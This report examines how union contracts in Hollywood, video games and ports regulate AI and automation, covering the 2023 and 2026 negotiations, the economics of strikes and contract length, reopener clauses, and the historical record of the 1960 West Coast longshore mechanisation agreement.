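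A 2012 reform in Spain generally ended an agreement's effect one year after notice, unless the parties had agreed otherwise. Employers could then wait out the year and hope for weaker terms. The labour reform of December 2021 removed this limit and produced the current text.

A Spanish port union with an AI rule in its agreement would therefore not face the American problem of impasse. The rule's wording would still matter, because the agreement's own terms come first, and a ban written only for the agreed duration might lapse when that period ends. Spanish employers can also use Article 82.3 to set aside certain terms, including those on work systems and job functions, for technical reasons such as a change in the means of production. The company must first consult the workers' representatives, and if they refuse, an arbitrator or a public commission can decide the dispute. An operator buying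 automated cranes could use this procedure even during the agreement's original term.

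## What happens to AI rules when they are renegotiated?

The status quo rule keeps an AI rule in force for a while, but the next round of bargaining decides what replaces it. Both sides time their offers to the expiry date because the union can strike from the following day. In 2017 the Hollywood writers and studios settled less than an hour before the strike deadline, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. In 2023 the studios sent the writers three complete packages in the last 17 days of the contract. AMPTP's timeline (2023) lists no further package until 11 August, more than three months into the strike.

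Two sets of rules have now been renegotiated. The Hollywood guilds won their first AI rules in 2023 and renegotiated them in 2026, and the dockworkers renegotiated their older automation rules in 2024 and early 2025. These renegotiations test whether a fixed end date leads the parties to improve the rules.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

Before the writers' contract expired on 1 May 2023, the Writers Guild (WGA) asked for a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, on using AI output as source material and on training AI on its members' work. The studios rejected all of this and offered an annual meeting about advances in technology, according to WGA (2023). AI was one of many disputes, and the guild estimated that its proposals as a whole were worth about $429 million a year to writers, and the studios' offer about $86 million.

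The writers struck for 148 days and won most of what they wanted on scripts and source material. On AI training, they won only the right to argue later that it was illegal or broke the contract. The guild also expected the technology to advance before the next negotiation. Mike Schur, a member of its bargaining committee, feared that before 2026 the studios might tell writers "we don't need you", as quoted in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023).

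The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for 118 days starting in July 2023. Early that November, it rejected what the studios called their "last, best, and final offer". Common Dreams reported that the union thought the AI terms did too little for highly paid actors. The two sides reached a deal within days.

According to DLA Piper (2023), that deal did not stop studios from training AI on performances, and a producer could still make a scan a condition of being hired. On training, the actors got a promise of regular meetings. In SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the union told members that the agreement was a framework to build on in two and a half years. It said it had not demanded a total ban because some uses of AI may fall outside the subjects on which employers must bargain, and because a ban would not bind companies that have no contract with the union.

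### The 2026 round

The actors started talks on 9 February 2026, months earlier than usual, and paused on 15 March to let the writers bargain. The writers settled on 4 April, 27 days before their contract expired. The actors resumed talks on 27 April and, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), settled on 2 May, 59 days before their own contract expired. AP described the actors' talks as "drama-free".

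Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the actors' chief negotiator, credited the earlier strikes and told AFP (*Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, 2026) that the studios had arrived "with a different perspective". John August, who co-chaired the writers' committee and was in his fifth round of talks, told TheWrap that past rounds had included weeks when nothing happened, but that this time the companies were ready on the first day. The unions were also less willing to fight, since more than 1,300 union-covered television writing jobs had disappeared between 2023 and 2024.

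The table compares the main 2026 amendments with the rules they changed. Every row except the last concerns only actors. The descriptions of the changes are taken from the Association of Talent Agents' summary and the memorandum published by the WGA.

| Subject | Rule in 2023 | Gap | Amendment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas made without a scan | An employment-based replica involved the actor's participation, such as a scan | Software can build a replica from the film's own footage | The same protections apply without a scan |
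| Alterations to a scene | No new consent within the work as "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | A producer could point to a script written after the shoot | Only a script the actor had by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| Dubbing into other languages | No consent | AI can imitate the actor's own voice in a language the actor doesn't speak | Consent, for productions that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |
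| Independently created replicas | Consent, with pay left to negotiation | No minimum pay | Day rate as the minimum, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
| Storing and selling replicas | No specific rule on storage | A leak or a sale could put a replica out of the union's reach | Limited access, and continuing liability after most transfers |
| Strikes | Use allowed if the actor had consented before the strike | A studio could collect consents in advance | No use that requires consent if the actor could refuse to work |
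| Synthetics | Notice to the union and bargaining | No standard for deciding when a use is justified | A value test, a fixed schedule and potentially higher damages |
| Training licences | Writers reserved their legal claims; actors got regular meetings | The union might never hear of a licence | Written notice and a meeting on request |

The rule on replicas made without a scan is the clearest example of a rule that was changed to keep up with technology. In 2023 the union told members that the two kinds of replica differed in whether the actor had physically taken part in making them. Software that works from ordinary footage made that test unreliable.

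The union knew about the gaps on dubbing and replica storage when it signed the agreement, rather than discovering them through three years of experience. In its 2023 guidance, it told members that the existing contract already permitted dubbing and that the new AI terms kept the exception. It also acknowledged that the agreement had no language on storing replicas. The union had to wait for a chance to win better terms on both.

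The writers changed their AI rules very little. August said before the talks that the 2023 protections had "held up" and that studios were not trying to replace writers with AI, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. A review can also sensibly leave a rule alone because it works. But his evidence was limited to what the guild could see.

Renegotiation does not guarantee that anyone looks closely at a rule. The sunset clauses in the writers' old contract were meant to force a fresh decision on terms the parties considered experimental. The writers' 2026 memorandum renews them all for the new term in a single item near the end of a 40-page document. None of the sideletters it names concerns AI.

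### Payment for training

Before the 2026 talks, August said that writers should get a share of the money if studios licensed their scripts to AI companies. He accepted that the studios own the copyright but argued that the contract has always required employers to pay writers for reusing their work. More than 97% of the guild members who voted had approved a list of demands that included expanding the AI protections, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda That Addresses Pay, Health Care and AI*.

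The demand for payment stalled quickly. TheWrap reported that the studios cited the collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI as proof that licensing was not yet a real source of income. The guild settled for notice and a meeting where payment could be discussed.

The unsettled law also made the licences hard to price. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel pointed out that only two federal district courts had ruled on whether training on creative work is fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner. He expected the studios to avoid major licences until their lawyers were sure of their position. If courts decide during the contract's term that AI companies need licences, the scripts will become more valuable, but the writers will have no contractual right to a share until they can bargain again.

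### The "Tilly tax"

SAG-AFTRA wanted film producers to pay a "Tilly tax" for using synthetics. In the version TheWrap described, a production would pay into a compensation fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. Crabtree-Ireland defended the idea during the talks, saying, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans" (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*).

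Two studio sources told TheWrap that the fee was unacceptable because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios generally dislike writing contract terms for a technology before there is an established way of using it, a reluctance that had helped cause the 2023 strike. The union accepted the value test and arbitration instead. Crabtree-Ireland argued that this could also deter studios from using synthetic performers, because a studio can't be sure an arbitrator will approve.

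The studios' objection has some merit, since a fee set too early could be far too high or too low. But the parties could have dealt with this uncertainty by letting the fee expire with the contract, as the directors' 2008 payment terms for online video did. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract also offered a model for a fixed fee.

### Four years in exchange for health money

In 2026 the writers were mainly concerned about their health fund, which had lost income as jobs disappeared while the cost of its in-network care rose 13% a year. The studios mainly wanted a longer contract. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* reported that the studios had asked for five years instead of the usual three. The two sides agreed on four.

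WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* openly tells members that the committee "agreed to four years in order to get" the increases the health fund needed. WGA projects at least $321 million in additional contributions over the term, with $280 million in new money from the companies and about $41 million from the writers' own parental leave fund. The companies' new money comes to about $70 million a year, compared with $22 million a year in 2017, when the guild won a projected $66 million over three years.

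The guild gave up an opportunity to renegotiate its AI rules in 2029 in return for money for health care. Nothing in its explanation suggests that either side chose a four-year term to suit the technology. The actors also accepted a four-year contract, with raises of 3% a year, compared with 7%, 4% and 3.5% under their 2023 contract. They got an extra 1% in employer pension contributions and a path to merging two pension plans, TheWrap reported.

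Members approved both deals by wide margins, but fewer of them voted than in 2023. The writers cast 4,738 votes, compared with about 9,000 on the deal that ended the 2023 strike. Of the actors who voted, 91.42% approved the deal, on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. In 2023 about 78% voted yes, on a turnout of about 38%, after a campaign in which the AI terms were a main objection. The change could mean that members were happier with the AI rules, or that a vote without a strike attracted less interest.

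### The dock strike and the two-part settlement

The dockworkers' union, the ILA, struck on 1 October 2024, the day after its contract ended. Its president, Harold Daggett, demanded "airtight" language against automation and semi-automation, along with a 77% raise over six years. Shortly before the strike, the employers' group, USMX, had offered a raise of nearly 50% and said it would keep the existing language on automation.

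After three days, the two sides agreed on a raise of about 62% over six years, left automation unresolved and extended the old contract to 15 January 2025.

Talks about technology broke down in mid-November over semi-automated yard cranes. In December President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders and publicly took their side, writing that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to dockworkers. Employers therefore faced a second strike days before Trump took office. The two sides announced a deal on 8 January, a week before the extension ran out.

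The signed text falls well short of the union's public demand because it allows semi-automated cranes. It continues the ban on full automation, but the employers had already offered to keep that. Compared with the employers' last offer before the strike, made in September, the union gained a staffing rule that removes much of the saving from the cranes at the busiest times.

### The video-game strike of 2024–25

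SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the large game companies was due to end in November 2022. The parties extended it and kept bargaining while performers went on working. In September 2023 members voted by more than 98% to authorise a strike, but the union did not call one until 26 July 2024.

By then the companies said they had agreed with the union on 24 of 25 proposals, including pay. The remaining dispute was about AI, especially who would be protected. A game may need one actor for a recognisable face and voice and another performer to swing a sword or fall down stairs. The second performer's movements can be used to animate a monster or soldier that looks nothing like them, so a rule limited to recognisable replicas would not cover that work. The union insisted that the AI terms protect everyone the contract covers.

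The strike lasted nearly eleven months. It put less pressure on the companies than a film strike does, because games in production before late August 2023 were exempt and many smaller developers signed interim agreements accepting the union's AI terms. Those agreements also helped the union by showing that studios could make games under its terms. In the final settlement, the companies accepted consent rules for replicas and raised pay by about 15% immediately, with three further raises of 3%.

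### What bargaining theory predicts

Economists have long found strikes puzzling. If both sides could foresee the settlement, they could sign it on the first day and share the money the strike would have cost. In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy explain disputes by private information, since the employer knows how much it can afford and the union doesn't. A very profitable employer loses a lot from each day of disruption, so it will pay more to settle early. An employer with less to lose can wait for a cheaper deal. Its willingness to endure a dispute is therefore better evidence of what it can afford than its claim that it can't pay.

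In their model the union also chooses between a strike and a holdout, in which members keep working under the terms of the expired contract while bargaining continues. A holdout hurts the employer less, but workers go on earning the old wage. The union is more likely to strike if inflation has eroded that wage, or if unemployment is low enough for strikers to find other work. In their data on US negotiations from 1970 to 1989, holdouts were far more common than strikes.

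The dock dispute fits this closely. During the contract that ended in 2024, dockworkers' top basic rate rose by roughly a tenth while consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so continuing to work at the old wage was costly. They struck until they had agreed on pay. They had much less to lose by waiting for a deal on automation, because the old contract already banned the technology they feared most. So they bargained over automation while working under the old terms, which is in effect a holdout.

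The same reasoning may explain why the writers and actors did not strike in 2026. Their last contracts had given them unusually large raises, film and television work was scarce, and they already had AI rules that would mostly have stayed in force after the contracts expired. In 2023, inflation had reduced the value of their pay, and the writers' contract had no AI article. The 2023 strikes also showed the studios how long the unions would stay on strike, which should make another strike less likely in a model where disputes arise from lack of information.

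The video-game dispute fits a model of wage bargaining less well, because it began as a long holdout and turned into a strike after the parties had largely settled pay. A plausible extension of the model is that waiting hurts a union more when its old contract has no AI rules and the technology keeps improving, because the companies could use that time to develop replicas without the consent terms the union wanted. The model better explains the strike's length, since a dispute that costs the employer little each day can last a long time before either side gives way.

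Four disputes are too few to test the theory, and it is easy to fit an explanation to disputes whose outcomes are already known. The model also treats bargaining as a dispute over one number, but contracts cover many subjects, so a union can accept a weak AI clause in exchange for something the employer would rather concede.

### Experience or bargaining power

If experience drives the changes, renegotiation should fix problems that appeared under the old contract. The amendments on scans and on later scripts appear to do this. Both are narrow and close a loophole in a rule the parties had already agreed on. The comparison between a synthetic and a digital replica also reflects that negotiators knew better in 2026 than in 2023 how much a replica can do.

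Several other changes are hard to explain by experience alone. SAG-AFTRA understood the dubbing exception in 2023 but won a consent requirement only in 2026, and that requirement does not take effect until July 2027. Employers and dockworkers had worked with semi-automated cranes in Virginia since 2007, so the 2025 staffing rule can hardly have depended on new facts about cranes. By then, however, the union had shown it would strike and had gained the incoming president's support.

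SAG-AFTRA won a fee on synthetics from advertisers in 2025 but failed to win one from film studios a year later. The union knew as much about synthetics in the second negotiation as in the first, but the employers' circumstances differed. If the studios' account is right, they could refuse partly because they had no current use of synthetics to defend. That makes the next round harder to predict. By 2030 the studios may have enough experience with synthetics to set a sensible fee, but they may also have productions that depend on them and so more reason to resist a fee.

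## How long should an AI agreement last?

When the Hollywood guilds renewed their contracts in 2026, the term increased from the usual three years to four. The 2023 strikes had delayed the start of the previous contracts. The writers' contract began on 25 September 2023 and the actors' on 9 November, according to WGA and SAG-AFTRA, so each lasted a little over two and a half years. The parties will now wait about 50% longer before they renegotiate the AI rules in full.

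AI progress has been speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only one developer, and studios may adopt new tools much more slowly than laboratories build them. Still, faster change seems to be a reason for shorter contracts.

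### The dispute over the fourth year

The studios wanted a longer term so that they could plan. A series ordered today may not start filming for a year, and a strike before then could stop it. According to TheWrap, the studios argued that even one more year without a strike would give them the security to produce more film and television, after a fall in new orders since 2023. After the writers' deal, the studios' alliance spoke of "long-term industry stability", according to the Associated Press' *Screenwriters union and Hollywood studios reach a surprise deal* (2026). But a longer contract doesn't oblige the studios to make anything, and fear of strikes was probably only one reason for the fall in orders.

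The unions expected something in return for the extra year. The writers accepted it in exchange for health funding, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) told members that the union agreed only after the employers had "made it worthwhile". The writers' negotiator John August noted that the guild had accepted four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later gone back to three.

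That may be harder than it sounds, because the studios usually press each guild to accept what another has conceded. The longer term has since spread to animation, where actors have approved two more four-year agreements (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, October 2026).

Critics objected to the longer contracts mainly because of AI. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* said "the catch" in the actors' deal was that they had no right to strike over AI until 2030. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) called the writers' extra year a "pretty notable concession" and predicted that AI would become a more difficult issue during the term.

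TheWrap had predicted in April that the actors would accept a longer term only if they could modify their AI protections during the contract. The Association of Talent Agents' list of AI changes includes no reopener, a clause that allows renegotiation before a contract expires. The union's best reply is that some of the new rules should adapt without one. For example, an arbitrator can apply the "significant additional value" test to software unknown in 2026.

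### What economists say about contract length

In *On Indexation and Contract Length* (1978), the economist Jo Anna Gray explained the length of labour contracts as a trade-off. Longer contracts mean fewer negotiations, each of which takes time and money and may lead to a strike, but they also give conditions more time to drift away from what the parties expected when they signed. Contracts should therefore be longer when negotiating is more burdensome and shorter when the future is more uncertain. Ronald Dye studied the same trade-off in *Optimal Length of Labor Contracts* (1985).

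Some evidence supports the prediction about uncertainty. In *Uncertainty and Labor Contract Durations* (2004), Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy studied US labour contracts from 1970 to 1995 and found that unions and employers signed shorter ones when inflation or the wider economy was harder to predict. These results may not apply to AI, because unexpected inflation visibly reduces the value of every wage in a contract, while an outdated AI clause may do little harm until a studio exploits it.

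Leif Danziger argued in 1988 that some kinds of uncertainty could lead to longer contracts, because a long contract insures workers against bad news. Rich and Tracy's results seem to count against this as a general rule, but the idea fits AI fairly well. If actors expect software to make them easier to replace, they may prefer to lock in today's protections for as long as they can.

Gray's paper also dealt with indexation, which ties wages to prices so that they adjust automatically. An indexed contract can last longer. Some AI rules adjust in a similar way. For example, the pay for a digital replica depends on the day rate, so it rises whenever the day rate does. The dock contract's focus on staffing and human control also helps its wording last.

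### An illustration with invented numbers

A simplified version of the trade-off fits in one line. Suppose that each round of bargaining costs *c*. The rules fit the technology perfectly on the day of signing, and after that the yearly cost of the misfit grows by *d* every year. If the contract lasts *T* years, bargaining costs an average of *c/T* a year. The misfit rises from zero to *dT*, so it averages *dT/2*. The total yearly cost is:

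*c/T + dT/2*

A longer term reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best term:

*T = √(2c/d)*

For example, if a round of bargaining costs $45 million and the misfit grows by $10 million a year, the best term is √(90/10), or three years. The table shows what happens if technology changes faster and the cost of bargaining stays the same. All the figures are invented.

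| Pace of change | *d* ($ million) | Best term | Yearly cost at best term ($ million) | Yearly cost of a three-year term ($ million) | Yearly cost of a four-year term ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 3 years | 30 | 30 | 31.25 |
| Twice as fast | 20 | 2.1 years | 42.4 | 45 | 51.25 |
| Four times as fast | 40 | 1.5 years | 60 | 75 | 91.25 |

The best term is inversely proportional to the square root of the pace, so it only halves when the pace quadruples. At the original pace, a fourth year adds only about 4% to the yearly cost. At four times that pace, a four-year contract costs about 50% more per year than one with the best term.

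Under the formula, Hollywood's contracts could also sensibly get longer while AI sped up. If the misfit grows twice as fast but a round of bargaining costs $160 million instead of $45 million, a four-year term is still the best choice. The 2023 strikes may have raised the cost of bargaining in this way, by making both sides expect more damage each time a contract ends.

However, the formula treats every cost as shared by both sides. The cost of an approaching strike deadline falls mostly on the studios, and the deadline gives the union its bargaining power. The union's best term is therefore shorter than the studios', and the two sides can settle the difference with money for health care or pensions.

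A company that spends heavily on something useful only under a particular agreement wants that agreement to last. Paul Joskow found in 1987 that power plants built beside a coal mine signed longer contracts with their suppliers than plants that could easily buy elsewhere. Port operators similarly buy cranes that last for decades, which may help explain why dock contracts on both US coasts run for six years.

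Bargaining power can also shift during the term. A union that expects to be weaker in 2030 gains from a long contract, but one that expects AI companies to start paying for scripts would have to wait longer to negotiate a share of the money.

A contract has one end date for many subjects that change at different speeds. Suppose AI accounts for only $2 million of the original $10 million yearly growth in misfit, and this part quadruples to $8 million while the rest stays the same. The total rises to $16 million, and the best term for the whole contract falls from three years to about 2.4. But if the parties could renegotiate the AI rules alone for $4 million, the best interval for those rules would be √(8/8), or one year. The economic case for shorter AI terms is therefore mostly a case for negotiating AI separately from the rest of the contract.

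### The three-year limit on blocking rival unions

US law does not set a maximum length for collective agreements, but it gives unions a reason to prefer three years. Under the NLRB's "contract bar" rule, a contract generally prevents a rival union, or workers who want no union, from seeking an election while it runs, but for no more than three years. The NLRB set that limit in *General Cable* (1962) and kept the contract bar after reviewing it in *Mountaire Farms* (2021).

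The writers' contract will therefore stop blocking such petitions in May 2029, a year before it ends, and the dock contract will in about October 2027, three years before it ends. The studios and port employers can't use this opening, because a contract binds the employer and the existing union for its whole term.

Members who thought their union's AI rules had become useless could in theory replace the union without waiting for 2030. But that is a drastic way to change one clause, and the Hollywood guilds and the longshoremen's union have no apparent serious rivals. The rule matters more because it puts mild pressure on union leaders to keep members reasonably satisfied during the last year of a long contract.

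### Changing the rules before the contract ends

An employer and a union can amend their contract at any time if both agree. General Motors and the United Auto Workers signed a five-year contract in 1950, but the union soon argued that such a long agreement had to be a "living document", and in 1953 the company agreed to improve it.

Neither side can usually force such a change. Under section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act, a party need not even discuss changing a term of a fixed-period contract unless the contract allows the parties to reopen it. A party may still have to discuss subjects that the two sides never dealt with. In *Jacobs Manufacturing* (1951), the NLRB required a company to discuss pensions during the contract because neither the contract nor the earlier negotiations had covered them. A union that negotiates a detailed AI article therefore gains an enforceable rule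 but loses much of its right to demand talks on the same subject before the contract expires.

Several devices can shorten the effective life of a rule without ending the contract:

| Device | Example | Effect during the term |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled change | Consent for AI dubbing, from July 2027 | Changes the rule automatically |
| Amendment committee | The writers' Contract Adjustment Committee | Can lead to a change in the rule, presumably only if both sides agree |
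| Reopener | The University of Oregon draft, in May 2028 | Forces both sides to negotiate |
| Technology committee | The dock contract's New Technology Committee | Decides how existing rules apply to a new machine |
| Regular meetings | Twice-yearly AI meetings between the writers and each studio | Permits discussion only |

Scheduled changes work only when the parties can foresee what will happen. The dock committee has real power over staffing but cannot lift the contract's bans.

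The writers' Contract Adjustment Committee, set up by Article 62, could do more. The 2026 memorandum recognises that the parties may amend the contract's provisions through this committee, and it does not exclude the AI article. The guild's 2020 contract shows how the parties linked the committee to another new technology. Article 64 covers the reuse of scripts in interactive programmes, a market that it describes as "in its infancy". It acknowledges that agreeing on terms for such markets is difficult. Either side can call a meeting of a joint committee every six months, and that committee may "make recommendations to the CAC regarding any suggested mid-term amendments". (The CAC is the Contract Adjustment Committee.)

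The AI article provides for the meetings but does not link them to the amendment committee, so they may mainly help the guild decide what to ask for in 2030.

The 2023 article also allows for changes in the law. As quoted in the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, it describes the legal position on generative AI as "uncertain and rapidly developing" and reserves each side's rights. If the courts decide that training on scripts needs the writers' permission, the guild can bring a claim immediately, without reopening the contract.

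Explicit reopeners for AI are harder to find. The writers' AI article, like the dock contract's technology article, has none. The closest equivalent in the actors' 2026 deal concerns vertical programmes, which are very short dramas watched on phones. If a studio starts making them "on more than an experimental basis", the union may ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for performers who negotiate individually. The parties could set a similar trigger for AI, such as a studio using synthetics in a certain number of roles, but the union would need a stronger remedy than publishing recommendations.

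A reopener does little unless the parties decide in advance what happens if they can't agree. If the old rule continues, the side that likes it has no reason to compromise. The contract could send the dispute to an arbitrator or let the union strike over that subject alone. In *Lion Oil* (1957), the Supreme Court upheld a strike during a contract that had become open to modification but had not ended. That contract did not prohibit strikes, so a union with a general no-strike clause would want an express exception.

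The studios would resist such an exception because it would remove part of the protection from strikes that they bargained for. Unions also have reason to be cautious, since a reopener usually lets either side propose changes, and the studios could use it to weaken the rules on consent or synthetics. The union would also have less to trade if it negotiated AI alone. A sensible compromise would keep the four-year term for pay and health care, reopen the AI article after two years, and send unresolved proposals to an arbitrator who could update the existing protections but not remove them. The studios would then know that a dispute over AI could not lead to a strike before 2030, and the unions would not have to wait four years to close a loophole.

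## Do such agreements change what happens to workers and technology?

The most useful evidence comes from a 1960 deal in which West Coast longshoremen let employers mechanise the docks in return for money and a wage guarantee. The employers' association recorded cargo and working hours for years afterwards. California's automated terminals have a shorter and more disputed record, and Hollywood's AI rules date only from 2023.

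### The West Coast agreement of 1960

Until 1960, union work rules limited how West Coast employers could handle cargo. A sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Goods on a pallet had to touch the dock on their way to the ship, and longshoremen might unpack and reload the pallet there. Eight men usually worked in the hold at each hatch.

*An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) explains why the longshoremen's union, the ILWU, gave up these rules. By 1957 its leaders saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo from ships, and they feared the government would step in if the union refused to change. They decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that the rules had given longshoremen.

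The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change their methods and use labour-saving devices, as long as they respected safety rules and did not overload individual workers. The minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four. Employers had to discuss staffing for new methods with the union, but if the two sides disagreed, the employer could impose its own staffing while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. On today's East Coast docks, the operator has to wait until the dispute is resolved.

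In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million already set aside under the 1959 contract, the fund came to $29 million. The yearly payment was about 5% of the $98 million employers spent on longshore labour in 1960. About $3 million a year went to early retirement and similar benefits, and $2 million to a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week.

The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and only if new methods, rather than a decline in trade, had reduced their work. If the money ran out, benefits would shrink in proportion. Employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day of an unauthorised stoppage.

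The agreement ran to 1 July 1966. Each June, either side could ask to review most of the main contract, including pay, but not the mechanisation terms. A contract that fixes pay but reopens the AI article would do the reverse.

### Results, and the strike of 1971

Keesling cites Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), which estimated that productivity was about 20% above its 1960 level by 1963 and 32% above it by 1964. Hartman attributed most of the increase to the end of restrictive work rules. Since the agreement ended those rules, this is fairly good evidence that it caused much of the early gain.

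This is still a before-and-after comparison, with no similar coast that lacked an agreement to compare against. Investment figures are a weak substitute. Pacific ports made nearly 71% of their 1946–1972 investment after 1960, compared with 61% for US ports as a whole. The agreement may have encouraged that investment, but so may growing trade.

The longer record, from the employers' association, looks different. It counts general cargo at full weight and dry bulk cargo at a fifth of its weight.

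| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (million) | Tons per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 |

While the 1960 agreement was in force, output per hour rose by 40%, but cargo grew by more than half, so longshoremen worked more hours than before. Their average week never fell below the guaranteed 35 hours. By June 1966 the unspent guarantee money had reached $13 million, and 8,726 longshoremen received $1,223 each from it. One 1966 estimate put employers' net gain at $120 million.

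The 1966 contract extended the deal for five years and raised the employers' payments to $34.5 million over the term. It focused mainly on retirement. A longshoreman aged 62 or over with 25 years' service could collect $13,000, but lost part of it if he kept working. The new contract had no wage guarantee.

Between 1966 and 1970, cargo rose by about a quarter and hours fell by about a quarter. The parties had reviewed the guarantee after more than five years in which all their experience suggested that nobody needed it, and had dropped it just before containers greatly reduced the work. A review at a fixed date can therefore mislead the parties if the technology is about to change faster than it did during the term.

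According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972), the union's demands in November 1970 included a 40-hour guarantee of work or pay and a claim to all waterfront work. Talks failed, and the ILWU began its first major strike since 1948 on 1 July 1971. The two sides disagreed over the guarantee, who would pack and unpack containers, whether employers could keep skilled men permanently instead of hiring them through the union hall, and ten cents an hour in the second year's wages. The strike lasted 134 days, in two parts separated by a court-ordered pause.

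The settlement restored a pay guarantee, this time of 36 hours a week, and partly funded it with a royalty of $1 a ton on certain containers packed or unpacked near the ports. Today's West Coast pay guarantee plan descends from that deal.

FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* gives a harsher explanation for the strike, arguing that in the 1960 agreement the union had surrendered job control and security in return for cash bonuses for retiring men. The figures partly support this. The men of 1960 did well, while those still working in 1970 had fewer hours to share and no guarantee. But the union's leaders had expected to lose the old rules anyway, and the figures can't show how much the union would have kept by refusing.

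### The temporary royalty that never ended

In New York, the ILA and employers responded to containers by putting a charge on them. They had sent the question to a three-man board chaired by Emanuel Stein, and USMX still prints the board's award of 16 November 1960 in the Master Contract.

Shipping lines had to pay into a fund for every container that workers outside the ILA packed or emptied away from the pier. The rate rose with the likely loss of work, from 35 cents a gross ton on a conventional ship to 70 cents on a ship partly converted for containers and $1 on a ship with more than two converted hatches or more than 40% of its cargo space fitted for containers.

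The board split on the rates and on backdating them to July 1960, but all three members agreed that the charge should run for the life of the existing contract. From 1 October 1961, the union could seek a higher rate if containers were having a substantially greater effect on jobs, and employers could seek a lower one if the effect had turned out to be small or had shrunk. If they could not agree, the dispute would go through the grievance procedure. This reopener had both a factual test and a way to break a deadlock, a combination the AI articles in Hollywood lack.

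More than sixty years later, the contract provides that the 1960 royalty "shall be continued". An appendix written for the 2012–2018 contract lists it at $1 a ton, one of six charges totalling $5.10. Shipping lines paid these on every ton that ILA members handled, with exceptions for some routes, so the charge no longer depended on who had packed the container. The contract reserves the 1960 royalty for cash payments to dockworkers. Compensation for lost work has in effect become part of their pay, although inflation has cut the royalty's value by about nine-tenths.

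The royalty continued past the award's end date because the people who received the money bargained over each renewal. Dockworkers would notice at once if it stopped, and a shipping line can plan for a known charge per ton. The West Coast guarantee had much weaker support in 1966 because nobody had needed it. What employers gained in the 1960 bargain also lasted, and the current West Coast contract repeats much of that bargain's wording on labour-saving devices.

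A rule is therefore more likely to become permanent if someone benefits from it every year. If film actors ever win a fee on synthetic performers, a charge meant to discourage the technology could likewise become income that members don't want to lose, which would give the union a reason to tolerate more of the technology.

### Automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach

Recent evidence on port automation comes mainly from two terminals, TraPac in Los Angeles and Long Beach Container Terminal. The shipping industry funded one study of these terminals and the union funded another, and the two studies reached opposite headline findings.

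*Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022), the industry's study, found that paid hours at the two terminals rose by 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% at the ports' other terminals. *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022), a study for the ILWU, estimated that automation eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021. *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (UCLA Labor Center, 2024), commissioned by the state of California, puts the union-funded estimate at 572 to 627 jobs, or 4.4% to 4.8% of about 13,000 dockworkers.

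The two results can both be true because they measure different things. Nacht and Henry compared total hours before and after automation. Flaming and Burns looked at hours per container, and at how work on land had changed relative to the harder-to-automate work on the ships.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the automated terminals handled 100 containers in 2015 with 100 hours of work. Nacht and Henry report that the number of containers more than doubled by 2021, so the terminals would then have handled at least 200 with 131.5 hours. Total hours would have risen by 31.5. But at the old rate, 200 containers would have needed 200 hours, so automation saved at least 68.5 hours, or about a third of the work on each container.

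Whether dockworkers as a group gained depends on where the other 100 containers would otherwise have gone. Local dockworkers gained 31.5 hours if the containers would have gone to ports elsewhere, but lost 68.5 hours if conventional terminals nearby would have handled them at the old rate. Automation reduced local dockworkers' total hours if more than about 32% of those containers would have gone to neighbouring terminals.

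According to the UCLA Labor Center's summary, the union's researchers found that the two terminals had increased their share of the ports' containers from 9% to 18%, mostly by taking cargo from conventional terminals. That would put the true figure well past the break-even point. The employers' best reply is that 2021 was not an ordinary year. At times more than 100 ships were waiting offshore, and Nacht and Henry describe the ports as effectively full. Without the denser terminals, some cargo would have had to go elsewhere. But Nacht and Henry also report that the two ports had been losing cargo to other coasts for years, so automation had not obviously been attracting it. The union's case looks stronger for normal years, though its figure of 572 jobs is an estimate of work that didn't happen and depends heavily on the comparison chosen.

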